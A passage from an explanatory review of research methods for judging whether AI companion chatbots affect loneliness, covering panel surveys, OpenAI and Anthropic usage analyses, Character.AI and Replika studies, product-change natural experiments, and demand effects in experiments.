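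Discarding suspicious answers can make chatbot use look rarer than it is, because real people who let ChatGPT write their responses are probably among its heavier users. A better protection is to recruit people individually, for example by writing to randomly chosen addresses, since one person then can't easily enroll under many names, but this doesn't stop a genuine participant from having a chatbot answer the questionnaire.

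### Loneliness and use at a single moment

A single survey cannot show whether chatbots make people lonely, even if every answer is honest and accurate. Recent surveys have also produced conflicting results on whether users are lonelier than other people. In the Gallup survey of more than 16,000 young people, those who used AI as a companion reported more loneliness, but Gallup's researchers say they cannot tell what explains the link.

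Chen, Yang and Chang (2026), in *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, found less loneliness, rather than more, among older people who used AI for companionship. They surveyed 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou, China, including 168 such users. After adjustment for health, household and digital circumstances, the users scored about 1.2 points lower than the others on a three-item loneliness scale, whose totals usually run from 3 to 9. The difference was 1.6 points among people with few friends and relatives to turn to and 0.7 points among the well connected.

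These results could mean that a chatbot comforts isolated people, or that the isolated people who take one up are the more outgoing ones or have a grandchild who visits and sets it up. The sample was not random, which makes it harder to tell which explanation is right.

In the same survey, users who were more emotionally dependent on the AI were lonelier, by about 0.75 points for each point on the dependence measure. This doesn't contradict the first finding, because it compares users only with one another. Like the first finding, it doesn't show the direction of cause.

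### Following the same people for a year

Researchers can learn more about the order of events by surveying the same people more than once. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. They did not ask anyone to change their habits, so the study measured ordinary use.

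The results depended on how Folk and Dunn measured loneliness. People who increased their social use of chatbots tended to report more emotional isolation, measured with a single question, at the next survey four months later. Chatbot use did not significantly predict a later decline on a broader measure of social connection, but people who felt less connected later tended to use chatbots more. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, which includes an interview with Dunn, feeling isolated also predicted later increases in use. The evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots is therefore more consistent than the evidence that chatbots make them lonelier.

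Dunn suggests that the results for the two measures differ because social connection is close to a stable self-image, which a few months of chatbot use would hardly change, while feelings of isolation come and go. This is plausible, but a single question is also a noisier measure, and a statistically insignificant result does not show that the effect is zero. To show that chatbot use affects isolation more than connection, researchers would have to compare the two effects directly.

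Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory. In an exploratory analysis, researchers look for patterns without committing to one specific test in advance, which makes false positives more likely. With two measures and two directions, there are four possible links. If none of them existed and the tests were independent, the probability of at least one false positive at the usual 5% threshold would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. The next step would be to pre-register the isolation result as a prediction and test it on new people.

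### The cross-lagged panel model

The standard method for asking which of two things predicts the other over time is the cross-lagged panel model. It consists of two equations, one for loneliness (L) and one for chatbot use (U):

L₂ = a + b × L₁ + c × U₁ + e

U₂ = p + q × U₁ + r × L₁ + s

The subscripts 1 and 2 stand for one survey and the next, so four surveys provide three steps. The constants a and p set the overall levels of loneliness and use. The carry-over terms b and q describe how strongly a person's earlier score predicts their later score on the same measure. The terms e and s cover whatever the equations leave unexplained, such as the effect of an illness between the surveys.

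The cross-lagged terms c and r are the ones of interest. If two people were equally lonely at the first survey but one used the chatbot an hour a day more, c is the expected difference in their loneliness at the second survey. If they used the chatbot equally at first but differed by one point in loneliness, r is the expected difference in their later use. A positive c means that heavier use predicts more loneliness later, and a positive r means that more loneliness predicts heavier use later.

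Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman showed in *A critique of the cross-lagged panel model* (2015) that these terms can mislead when people differ in lasting ways. Suppose Rosa and Jo both score 6 for loneliness in March, but Rosa's usual level is 4 and Jo's is 7. By July both are back to their usual levels, so Rosa's score has fallen and Jo's has risen. If people who are usually lonelier also tend to use chatbots more, Jo is probably the heavier user. Across many such pairs, heavier users would end up lonelier than lighter users who started with the same score, so c would be positive even if chatbots had no effect on anyone.

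Their solution is to separate each person's usual level from the ups and downs around it. The loneliness equation then becomes:

(L₂ − usual L) = b × (L₁ − usual L) + c × (U₁ − usual U) + e

The equation for use changes in the same way. Now c describes whether a person is lonelier than usual after using the chatbot more than usual. Jo's steady heavy use no longer counts toward c, because it is normal for her. Estimating usual levels takes at least three surveys, and Folk and Dunn had four. Their conclusion that increased use predicts increased isolation is about change within a person, so testing it requires this version of the model or a similar one.

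Separating out each person's usual levels removes confounders that stay constant and have a constant effect, such as a shy temperament. It does not remove confounding by events during the study. Suppose a woman's relationship ends in June. She starts talking to a chatbot that week, but her loneliness peaks in October, after friends she shared with her partner have drifted away. Because her chatbot use rose before her loneliness did, the chatbot would appear to have caused loneliness that actually came from the break-up. Researchers can ask about break-ups, bereavements and lost jobs at every survey, but they will miss some relevant events.

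A chatbot might comfort someone for an evening but reduce their contact with friends over several weeks, and surveys four months apart would record only what remained of the two effects. If the loneliest participants stopped answering during the year, the results could also hide harm or falsely suggest it, depending on how much those participants had been using chatbots.

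## Usage logs, donated conversations and product changes

Usage logs do not rely on people's memory, so they include conversations that users have since forgotten. But they do not show how lonely someone was before a conversation, or whether they called a friend afterwards. Researchers therefore often combine logs with questionnaires, or compare what people wrote before and after an event.

### OpenAI's search for emotional conversations

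The 28-day trial by Phang and colleagues was half of a larger project. For the other half, team members at OpenAI analysed more than 3 million ordinary ChatGPT conversations, beginning in late 2024. They focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk aloud with the model, because they expected speech to encourage emotional use.

To protect privacy, nobody on the team read the conversations. They used a language model to answer 25 set questions, which they call classifiers, about them. Five are broad and cover signs of loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem and dependence. Of the 20 narrower questions, twelve are about the user's messages, such as whether the user seeks comfort, six are about the chatbot's, such as whether it calls the user "honey", and two are about exchanges, such as agreeing to be boyfriend and girlfriend. The program runs a narrow question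 only if the answer to a related broad one was yes. This saves a lot of computing because most conversations have little emotional content, but a wrong "no" to the broad questions can miss everything the narrow ones would have found.

The team compared two groups of voice users. Each day they identified the 1,000 people who had sent the most voice messages, added any newcomers to a group of "power users", and followed everyone in it until the study ended. The other group was a random sample of voice mode users. Power users triggered all the classifiers more often, in some cases more than twice as often.

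Emotional use was concentrated in a small group, even among the heaviest voice users. The team tracked the conversations of about 6,000 power users over three months, including only people who held more than 80% of their conversations in English. On most classifiers, most of these people triggered a positive answer in fewer than 1% of their conversations or never. The rate rose steeply in the top tenth, and for a few people it exceeded half of their conversations.

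For people with at least 14 days of use, the team also fitted a straight line to each classifier's daily rate. Most lines were flat or falling, and a minority rose. Researchers cannot tell from the logs whether a rise came from the chatbot's behaviour or from something in the person's life. The falling lines are hard to interpret because people entered the group on a day of unusually heavy use. If such days tend to be emotional, regression to the mean would produce some decline.

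A pop-up survey drew 4,076 responses, 1,743 of them from power users. Their answers were similar to those of the other respondents, although power users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend and to expect distress if its voice or personality changed. The pop-up appeared only on the website, while voice mode was at first available only on phones, so the survey probably missed many of the people it was meant for.

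Among the roughly 400 people who had answered the survey and held most of their conversations in English, those who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the emotional classifiers more often. This is useful evidence that the classifiers detect something real, since the team had otherwise checked them only against a small set of internal examples. But it doesn't show that they measure emotional dependence, because a person can consider a chatbot a friend and still manage well without it.

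The project also gives a clear example of confounding. In a preliminary sample of 398,707 conversations, most classifiers flagged voice conversations 3 to 10 times as often as text conversations. But when the trial randomly assigned people to voice or text, voice users did not clearly show more emotional behaviour. People who want an emotional conversation probably tend to choose voice.

### False positives in long conversations

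A classifier that occasionally makes mistakes will make more of them in a long conversation. If it wrongly flags a message with probability f, and one flagged message is enough to count the whole conversation as emotional, then the chance of a false positive in a conversation of n messages is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of unemotional messages as emotional and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is about 10% in a conversation of 10 such messages and 63% in one of 100. Heavy users tend to have longer conversations, so these errors alone could make them look more emotional.

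Phang and colleagues used this rule of one flagged message in their trial. For the 3 million platform conversations, they asked the model each question once about the whole transcript, so the formula does not apply directly. But a longer transcript still contains more passages the model could misread.

To correct the trial results, they estimated how often a conversation would count as emotional if it had a standard length. For a conversation with N messages, of which m are flagged, the adjusted score is the chance that K messages drawn at random include at least one flagged message:

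adjusted score = 1 − C(N − m, K) / C(N, K)

C(N, K) is the number of ways to choose K messages from N. For example, if a conversation has 40 messages, one of them flagged, and the standard length is 10, the adjusted score is 1 − C(39, 10) / C(40, 10) = 0.25, instead of 1. After this correction, the heaviest users in the trial scored somewhat lower, but the overall pattern stayed the same. Conversation length alone is therefore unlikely to explain the concentration of emotional use on the platform, although the team did not repeat the check on the platform data.

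A drawback of the correction is that a person who writes "you're the only one I can talk to" once in a long chat about recipes also gets a score of 0.25, even if the classifier was right about that message.

### What company percentages count

Later company figures look small, partly because of what companies count. In a 2025 post on sensitive conversations, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week and 0.03% of messages showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The share of users is five times higher because one such message is enough to count a person, even if most of their other messages are ordinary. ChatGPT had more than 400 million weekly users in early 2025, and 0.15% of 400 million is 600,000 people.

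In *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (2025), Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, classified 2.9% of about 4.5 million conversations as "affective", meaning personal exchanges that people began out of emotional or psychological need. This category includes relationship advice, coaching and counselling as well as companionship and romantic role-play. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations.

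These numbers can't be used to compare how common emotional attachment is among users of Claude and ChatGPT. Asking how to handle a quarrel with a colleague would count toward Anthropic's 2.9%, but probably not toward OpenAI's 0.15%. Even with the same definition, a share of conversations can't be converted into a share of people. If 1,000 users have 20 conversations each, and 100 of the 20,000 conversations are emotional, the share is 0.5% whether 100 people had one each or 10 people had ten each. The second case is more worrying for the people involved, so a company reporting on dependence should count people as well as conversations.

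### Conversations donated by Character.AI users

Researchers outside the companies can ask users to donate their conversations. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, where people talk with fictional characters, simulated partners and other personas. Of these, 237 also donated 4,664 chat sessions containing 464,687 messages. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in 2026. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), cited earlier, is a previous version of it.

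The survey measured well-being with six items on life satisfaction, positive feelings, negative feelings, loneliness, support and belonging. The researchers identified companionship use in three ways, and each was associated with lower well-being. The table gives regression coefficients adjusted for characteristics such as age, gender and relationship status. The last two columns show how the association between companionship use and well-being changes as intensity or self-disclosure rises.

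| Measure of companionship use | Link with well-being | Change with greater intensity | Change with greater self-disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main reason the person gave for using chatbots | −0.48 | −0.31 | −0.38 |
| The person's own description of the relationship | −0.32 | 0.01 (not significant) | −0.11 (not significant) |
| Share of donated sessions about companionship | −0.27 | −0.13 (not significant) | No estimate |

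More intense use was associated with higher well-being overall, with a coefficient of 0.27 in the first of these analyses. The intensity scale covers emotional connection and how much chatbots are part of daily life, as well as time spent and the number of chatbots used, so people who are enthusiastic about their chatbots score high.

The link between companionship and lower well-being was stronger among intense users, but intense companionship users were no worse off than lighter ones. Among people who gave another main reason for using chatbots, more intense use went with higher well-being, with a coefficient of 0.30. Among those who gave companionship as their main reason, the coefficient was 0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01, or practically zero. The result for self-disclosure is more troubling, because companionship users who were more willing to confide in chatbots reported lower well-being, with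 a coefficient of 0.08 − 0.38 = −0.30. Both patterns reached statistical significance only when the researchers relied on people's stated main reason, so they need confirmation in new data.

People with fewer close friends and relatives were also more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship. Zhang and colleagues found no evidence that this use made up for the lower well-being associated with a small social network.

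Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their one-off survey, like others, cannot establish cause. People in distress may have more to confide. Motive and outcome also partly overlap, because the well-being score includes loneliness and belonging, and people often seek company because they are lonely and lack a sense of belonging. The university's own account of the work, Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), has a headline that is stronger than the data support.

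### Stated motives and actual chats

The donated sessions contained far more emotional material than people's stated motives would suggest. Few people gave companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 80.3% of the sessions included requests for emotional or social support, and 68.0% included romantic or intimate role-play. Among donors who said they mainly wanted entertainment, the shares were about 80% and 79%.

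Some people probably under-report emotional use because they are embarrassed or drift into it without noticing. Role-play may also explain part of the gap between what users report and what their conversations show. A woman who plays a wounded knight comforted by a healer may be enjoying the story as she would a novel, and could honestly describe her use as entertainment. OpenAI told its classifiers to ignore fiction that users asked for help writing. Separating the user's feelings from the character's is much harder on Character.AI, where much of the conversation is role-play. Some of the suicidal thoughts found in 18.0% of high-disclosure conversations may also be fictional, but a company could not safely assume so in any particular case.

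One language model summarised each session and another categorised the summary. Three human annotators agreed with the categories 93% of the time on average. But they were judging answers the model had already given, and people tend to accept a plausible answer. Having them categorise the sessions without seeing the model's answers would have been a stricter test.

Donors are also an unusual group. About one in five survey respondents donated any chats, for an extra $20. They had to install a browser extension and download files, which favours people comfortable with computers. They could also choose which sessions to share, and may well have left out the most intimate. All had used Character.AI for over a month and talked to at least three characters, so the study excludes people who tried it briefly or are devoted to a single companion.

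Zhang and colleagues partly adjusted for this with a Heckman selection model, which estimates how likely each person is to donate and uses that estimate to correct the well-being results. The correction works best with a variable that affects donation but is otherwise unrelated to well-being, and such a variable is hard to find here. It also cannot recover the conversations that donors held back. Company logs include those conversations, but companies rarely know how their users are doing offline, which a survey paired with donated chats can measure.

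### Difference-in-differences

Public posts offer another way to follow people over time without asking them to remember anything. Researchers often analyse such records with difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another:

effect = (users after − users before) − (comparison group after − comparison group before)

Suppose 4% of the posts by future chatbot users express loneliness, rising to 7% in the year after they start. In a comparison group, the share rises from 2% to 3%. The estimated effect is (7 − 4) − (3 − 2) = 2 percentage points. Comparing the two groups only after the users started would have given 4 points, and comparing the users only with their earlier selves would have given 3. The method removes the effects of lasting differences between the groups and of changes that affect everybody, such as a rise in loneliness over the winter.

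The estimate depends on the parallel-trends assumption that, without the chatbot, the users' average would have changed by the same amount as the comparison group's. In the example, the users' share of lonely posts would have risen by 1 point, to 5%. If many users had just been through a break-up and the share would have reached 7% anyway, the true effect is zero.

Researchers can test the assumption indirectly by checking whether the groups followed similar trends beforehand. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026), a study of online communities before and after ChatGPT's launch, also repeats the calculation using placebo dates before the launch, when there should be no effect. If an effect appears anyway, the groups were already diverging. As with repeated surveys, neither check rules out confounding by events that coincide with the start of chatbot use.

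### Replika users on Reddit

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues used this method in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025), a study led from Aalto University in Finland. They searched Reddit's main Replika forum for people who had written "my Replika" or "my Rep" and found 3,451. They used the date of each person's first post or comment in any of seven Replika forums as the starting date, and collected what that person wrote across Reddit in the year before and the year after.

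The researchers used three comparison groups. The first had posted in forums about ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, which helps separate the effect of a companion from that of chatbots in general. The second had posted about the voice assistants Alexa and Google Assistant. The third came from forums about films and cute animals and had not posted about AI assistants. The researchers assigned its members artificial starting dates.

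The researchers then matched Replika users with people in the comparison groups who had similar propensity scores. A propensity score here is the probability, estimated from a person's earlier activity and language, of being in the Replika group. Matching left 1,984 Replika users and between 5,657 and 6,770 people in each comparison group.

Replika users' posts showed more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts after the starting date, relative to all three comparison groups. The share of posts with signs of loneliness changed by 0.44 to 0.58 percentage points more than in those groups, and the difference for suicidal thoughts was 0.61 to 1.39 points. Replika users also wrote more about other people and relationships.

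Yuan and colleagues found that Replika users' loneliness hardly changed from before to after (0.03), while loneliness in the comparison groups fell by 0.30 to 0.47. This still counts as harm if Replika users would otherwise have become less lonely too, so the conclusion depends almost entirely on the parallel-trends assumption. The team checked that assumption by looking at smoothed graphs of the earlier year and saw no systematic divergence.

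Separate interviews give good reason to doubt the assumption anyway. The 18 companion users whom the team interviewed often said they had turned to a chatbot when they were lonely, grieving or going through a breakup, according to *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, a summary from the Finnish research institute HIIT. If Replika users on Reddit did the same, they were entering a bad period just as the comparison began.

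The starting date is another problem, because it marks someone's first post in a Replika forum, not their first use of Replika. A person might use the app contentedly for two years and join a forum only when something goes wrong. Joining may also change what people write. Posts in Replika forums appear only from the starting date onwards, and people in such forums are likely to discuss loneliness whether or not they have become lonelier.

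The classifiers that measured loneliness and suicidal thoughts were about 90% accurate on test posts, but when such posts are rare, most of those flagged can still be false positives. If 10 posts in 1,000 express loneliness and the classifier is right 90% of the time for both kinds of post, it will flag 9 of the lonely posts and 99 of the others. These errors distort a comparison of changes less, provided they affect every group equally. They may not, because a Replika user who writes "I told my Replika I felt alone last year" could trigger the classifier while describing an old problem.

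According to HIIT, Aalto's researchers say their findings do not settle whether emotional support from AI is good or bad. The study gives reason to investigate harm further, but it does not reliably estimate how much harm Replika causes.

### When a company changes the product

A product update can serve as a natural experiment, an event outside the researchers' control that changes conditions for many people at once. Users do not choose when an update happens, so it is less likely than a first download to coincide with trouble in their own lives.

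Replika's removal of erotic role-play is the best-studied product change. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the app to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Luka, the app's developer, tightened its age checks and removed the feature worldwide. In late March it let people who had joined before February switch the feature back on.

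De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums in January and February 2023. The daily share of negative posts rose by an average of 11 percentage points after the removal. It had fallen by 1 point around the same date in 2022, so the difference-in-differences is 11 − (−1) = 12 points. The difference was 15 points when they used another Replika update as the comparison. Posts that mentioned mental health problems increased from 4 (0.13% of posts) before the removal to 63 (0.65%) after it.

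De Freitas and colleagues caution that this part of their research cannot establish cause. They are probably too cautious about the posts themselves, since it is hard to think of anything else that would have angered Replika users in particular that month. Their caution is justified, though, when it comes to the mental health of Replika users in general. Mentions of refunds rose from 3 posts to 321, far more than mentions of mental health, so much of the reaction was ordinary anger at losing something people had paid for. The automated labels were also imperfect, since human readers who checked 100 posts classified as sad found that 65 explicitly expressed sadness and 40 linked it to the loss of the person's Replika.

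The larger problem is that the removal changed who was posting. The average number of posts a day rose from 93 to 374. If an update badly upsets 100 of an app's 1,000 users, and half of them post about it but only 5% of the other 900 do, the forum will contain 50 upset people and 45 others. More than half of those posting are upset, although only 10% of users are. Comparing the same people's posts before and after would reduce this bias, but it would still miss anyone who never posts. Some of those people may not have noticed the update, and others may have been too ashamed or distressed to write about it.

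De Freitas and colleagues tested the cause more directly by asking 320 users of AI companions to imagine an update. Those who imagined that their companion had turned cold rated how much they would mourn it at 51 on average on a 100-point scale, compared with 8 for those who imagined no change. The option to restore the old companion lowered the average from 51 to 39. This supports Luka's decision to bring the feature back for existing users, although people may be poor judges of how a real loss would feel.

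Character.AI made a more drastic change when it ended open-ended conversations for users under 18 on 25 November 2025. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of how young people use the app, describes the restriction but does not measure its effects. Researchers could compare 17-year-olds, who lost access, with 18-year-olds, who kept it. But according to the same study, the app enforces its age limits weakly, and young people can easily sign up with a false age. If 40% of the 17-year-olds kept their access this way, the measured difference would be only 60% of the effect of losing access. Others might move to another chatbot, in which case the comparison would estimate the effect of the restriction rather than the effect of going without AI companions. The effect of the restriction may well be what a legislator considering a similar ban wants to know.

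The withdrawal of GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model known for its warm manner, would be harder to analyse. OpenAI removed it in August 2025 when it released GPT-5, restored it for paying users within days after protests, and retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. Many users wrote publicly that they had lost a friend, but their posts have the same bias as those from Replika's forums. Only paying users regained the model, but they differ from other users in too many ways for a simple comparison. OpenAI could learn more from its own logs by following everyone who had regularly used GPT-4o, including those who never complained, and comparing them with equally heavy users of other models. Retiring the model for a random share of accounts first would have been an even better method.

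## Single-session experiments and demand effects

In a typical single-session experiment, researchers measure how lonely or upset people feel, randomly assign them to a chatbot conversation or another activity, and measure them again. The estimated effect is the change in one group minus the change in the other, as in difference-in-differences, but random assignment means researchers do not have to assume parallel trends. Subtracting the first score also makes the estimate more precise, because people differ widely in how lonely they usually are.

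### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) reports four experiments with American adults recruited online. The researchers published their planned analyses in advance. In the first experiment, participants spent 15 minutes with a cheerful chatbot named Jessie, with another participant, on YouTube, or alone doing nothing. A fifth group talked to the same chatbot but was told it was a person. Everyone rated three statements, such as "I feel left out", before and after the 15 minutes, which gave a loneliness score from 0 to 100 each time.

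| Activity | People analysed | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 54 | 33.51 | 26.75 | −6.76 |
| Chatbot mistaken for a person | 32 | 42.70 | 32.83 | −9.87 |
| Another participant | 46 | 38.40 | 31.29 | −7.11 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.89 | 28.82 | −3.07 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.19 | 46.10 | +4.91 |

The chatbot clearly did better than doing nothing, but about two-fifths of that gap arose because people left alone with their thoughts became lonelier. The evidence that it did better than YouTube is much weaker. De Freitas and colleagues found a statistically significant drop in loneliness after the chatbot and not after YouTube, but that does not establish that the two drops differ. The difference between them is 3.7 points, and the reported test statistics imply a standard error (the typical size of chance variation) of about 2.4, so it could easily be due to chance.

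Exclusions also meant that the groups analyzed were no longer purely random. Of 601 recruits, 305 were excluded for failing a comprehension check, mostly on one confusing question, although the results held when the team included those people. Only 37% of the deception group believed that the chatbot was human, and the team dropped the rest. Those who remained had started out lonelier than any other group, which may partly explain their larger improvement.

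A later experiment with 1,381 people provides better evidence, because everyone talked to a chatbot built on the same model, GPT-4. One version was the caring companion, another was a general assistant told to be formal and avoid personal interaction, and a third could help only with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with the companion and 2.1 with the assistant, and rose by 0.5 with the limited chatbot. The standardised effect of the companion was 0.38 compared with the assistant and 0.50 compared with the limited chatbot.

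Participants also rated how heard the chatbot made them feel, and the companion averaged 71 out of 100, compared with 25 for the assistant. These ratings statistically explained more of the companion's advantage than ratings of its competence did. Participants were not randomly assigned to feel heard, so this is only suggestive evidence that feeling heard produced the advantage. The published version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), adds evidence that distraction and self-disclosure alone do not explain the benefit. The assistant was much colder than ChatGPT usually is, which limits how well the comparison applies to ordinary chatbots.

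### The same session every day for a week

The team ran a one-week study to test whether the relief would continue. Some participants talked to the companion for 15 minutes a day, while a comparison group only answered the loneliness questions, which took about a minute and a half. The analysis covered the 314 chatbot users and 362 comparison participants who completed all seven days. More chatbot users dropped out (23%, against 14% of the comparison group), but including the dropouts from both groups gave similar results.

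Across the week, average loneliness fell from 36.6 before a session to 30.7 after it, a standardised effect of 0.20. On four of the seven days, chatbot users were significantly less lonely after their sessions than the comparison group.

The relief showed little sign of accumulating. Before their sessions, chatbot users were about as lonely as the comparison group, which had no sessions and averaged 37.1 on day 2, 35.0 on day 3 and 33.1 on day 5. Loneliness fell by roughly a point a day in both groups over the week. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that the daily check-ins may themselves have felt supportive. Without the comparison group, the decline would have looked like a benefit of the chatbot. The published version accordingly describes "momentary reductions in loneliness".

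### Equal comfort, different reliance

The way a chatbot comforts people may affect their later reliance on it more than it affects their relief. Wang (2026), in *How emotional response styles of generative AI companions shape adaptive emotion regulation*, assigned 380 adults in Guangzhou, China, to one of two versions of a companion. Participants described a recent event that had upset them, then exchanged three messages each way with the chatbot. Both versions acknowledged the person's feelings. One then helped the person reinterpret the event and choose a step to take. The other offered soothing reassurance, stressed that it would always be available, and encouraged the person to come back for comfort.

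Negative feelings fell by 1.67 points on a seven-point scale with the coaching version and 1.61 with the reassuring one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants rated the two versions about equally warm and helpful. Because everyone talked to a chatbot, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the conversation from the effects of writing about the event or the passing of a few minutes.

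The groups differed later. After a three-minute break, participants read about a new setback and wrote down how they would deal with it without AI. Negative feelings fell by 0.99 points in the coaching group and 0.71 in the reassurance group. Raters who did not know which chatbot each person had used scored the coaching group's strategies slightly higher (7.92 against 7.56 out of 12). The reassurance group felt more strongly that they would need the AI for similar relief in future (4.32 against 3.31 on a seven-point scale) and reported stronger intentions to rely on it (3.68 against 3.05).

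Wang does not call this emotional dependence, which would require evidence of repeated behaviour over time. The questions also resembled the chatbots' messages. A person who has just read "come back whenever you need me" may agree that they would need to come back simply because the phrase is fresh in their mind. When Wang removed the questions closest to the chatbots' wording, the differences in perceived need and intended reliance shrank by 27% and 34% respectively, but both remained significant.

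The difference in actual behaviour was less certain. At the end, participants could ask for another AI response or continue alone with written guidance. In the reassurance group, 36.8% asked for the AI response, compared with 27.9% in the coaching group. The odds of asking were about 1.5 times as high in the reassurance group, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.98 to 2.32, so the data are compatible with no difference or with a large one.

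### Imagining a chatbot

In a vignette study, participants read about a situation and say how they would respond, without talking to a chatbot. *Emotionally intelligent AI chatbots improve mental health but destroy real-world social ties* (Petrova, 2026) describes one in which Shaphali Gupta, Sumit Saxena and Sonia Kataria asked 167 college students to imagine feeling lonely and turning to a digital friend. Half read about an empathetic chatbot and half about one that gave generic replies. Students who read about the empathetic chatbot expected to feel better but less connected to other people. In a second study, 350 students gave similar answers, and the pattern was stronger among those who imagined the chatbot as a figure in their room.

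Vignettes let researchers control every word the chatbot says without exposing anyone to a risky product. But no student in these studies lost touch with a friend, so the experiments don't support the headline's claim about destroyed ties. The students may just have reported a familiar theory about what chatbots do to people.

These forecasts can be wrong. In the 15-minute experiment, participants also predicted how they would feel on a measure combining loneliness and disconnection. They expected to score 43.6 after talking to the chatbot but scored 34.5. In the week-long study, a separate group's predictions were closer: they expected a drop of 4.4 points per session, and the actual drop was 5.9. If people can misjudge their own feelings 15 minutes ahead, their forecasts about friendships over months deserve even less trust.

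### How demand effects arise

Experiments that use real conversations have their own weakness, which starts with the fact that participants can't be blinded. Patients in a drug trial can take a pill without knowing whether it contains the drug, but people talking to a chatbot usually know what it is. De Freitas and colleagues tried to deceive participants about this, and most weren't fooled.

Someone who answers questions about loneliness, chats with a caring AI and then answers the same questions again can easily guess that the researchers hope for a lower score. Participants may report one because they want to help or because they worry about their standing. In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026) note that people on paid survey platforms need high approval ratings and may fear rejection if they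 disappoint a researcher.

Repeating the questions can also influence the answers. A participant who remembers answering 40 may say 40 again to seem consistent, which hides a real change. Another may switch to 30 because being asked again seems to call for a different answer. *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* notes that Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021) found little distortion from repeated questions, but relied on only six experiments with experienced survey-takers.

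To test whether asking about loneliness twice created the difference between groups, De Freitas and colleagues asked 713 people only after the session. Loneliness scores averaged 25.6 in the companion group and 36.9 in the limited-chatbot group, a standardised effect of 0.40. The gap was no smaller than when people had also answered the questions beforehand, so repetition probably did not create it. Participants could still have guessed the study's purpose from the final questions.

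Random assignment does not remove the problem, because the assigned activity can itself cause the demand effect:

observed effect = true effect + demand effect in the chatbot group − demand effect in the comparison group

If people in both groups lower their answers by 3 points to please the researcher, the difference between the groups doesn't change. But if chatbot users lower theirs by 5 points and YouTube viewers by 1, the chatbot appears 4 points more helpful than it is.

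### Expectation and novelty

A demand effect changes what people report without changing how they feel. Suppose Mina's loneliness score drops from 40 to 30 after a chat. If she feels as lonely as before but wants to be a good participant, the drop is a demand effect. If she feels better because she believed the chat would help, it is an expectation effect, and her relief is real, as with a placebo. A study of everyday benefits might count that relief, since people who download an app that promises comfort also expect it to help. A study of what the chatbot's replies contribute should subtract it.

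Participants felt better after the 15-minute sessions than they had predicted, so simple optimism does not readily explain the results. But YouTube viewers did too (36.8 against a predicted 45.1), so people may underestimate how good many pleasant activities will make them feel, or overstate how good they feel after any of them.

Mina might also feel better because talking to such a chatbot was new and interesting. That improvement would be real too, but it should fade with repetition. In the week-long study, the drop in loneliness was largest on the first day, then smaller but similar on each of the next six. Novelty may explain the extra relief on the first day, but a week is too short to tell whether the rest would last.

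### Ways to reduce the problem

The most useful protection against demand effects is an active comparison, meaning an activity that participants could equally expect to help. Two friendly chatbots that differ in one feature meet this standard better than a companion and a chatbot that discusses only grammar, because people given the grammar chatbot may work out that they are in the comparison group or may be annoyed by it.

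Researchers can also hide the hypothesis behind a cover story. Wang told participants only that the study was about emotional experiences with an AI assistant and did not mention that there were two versions. But Wang did not ask them afterwards what they thought the study was testing, so nobody knows how many guessed the hypothesis. To hide it further, a researcher could mix the loneliness questions with others about sleep, boredom and the chatbot's grammar.

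Participants often find it harder to adjust their behaviour than a rating, especially when the behaviour takes time or money. Researchers can record whether people request another conversation, as Wang did, or how long they stay after saying goodbye, as in experiments on farewell messages. Participants can still act to please the researchers, and a choice has several possible motives, so behavioural outcomes work best alongside questionnaires.

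### Putting bounds on a demand effect

Researchers can test how sensitive answers are to demand effects by telling participants what they expect to find. In the method from *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2018), researchers randomly assign some people within each arm to read that they expect participants to give higher answers than they normally would, and others to read that they expect lower ones. If these messages affect answers at least as much as any hints already in the study, the average answer without demand effects lies between the two groups' averages.

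The table shows invented results for an experiment on loneliness. The figures are the number of points by which loneliness fell.

| What participants read | Companion | Comparison activity |
|---|---|---|
| No message | 8 | 2 |
| "We expect more relief than normal" | 9 | 4 |
| "We expect less relief than normal" | 6 | 1 |

The ordinary estimate is 8 − 2 = 6 points. The lowest plausible effect assumes that demand had inflated the companion's score and held down the comparison score:

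lower bound = 6 − 4 = 2

upper bound = 9 − 1 = 8

The lower bound is above zero, so demand effects alone could not account for the benefit, although the true effect might be a third of the ordinary estimate. If the comparison group had reported 7 points of relief after reading that researchers expected more, the lower bound would be 6 − 7 = −1, and the experiment could not rule out that the companion had no benefit. A full analysis would widen the bounds to allow for sampling error.

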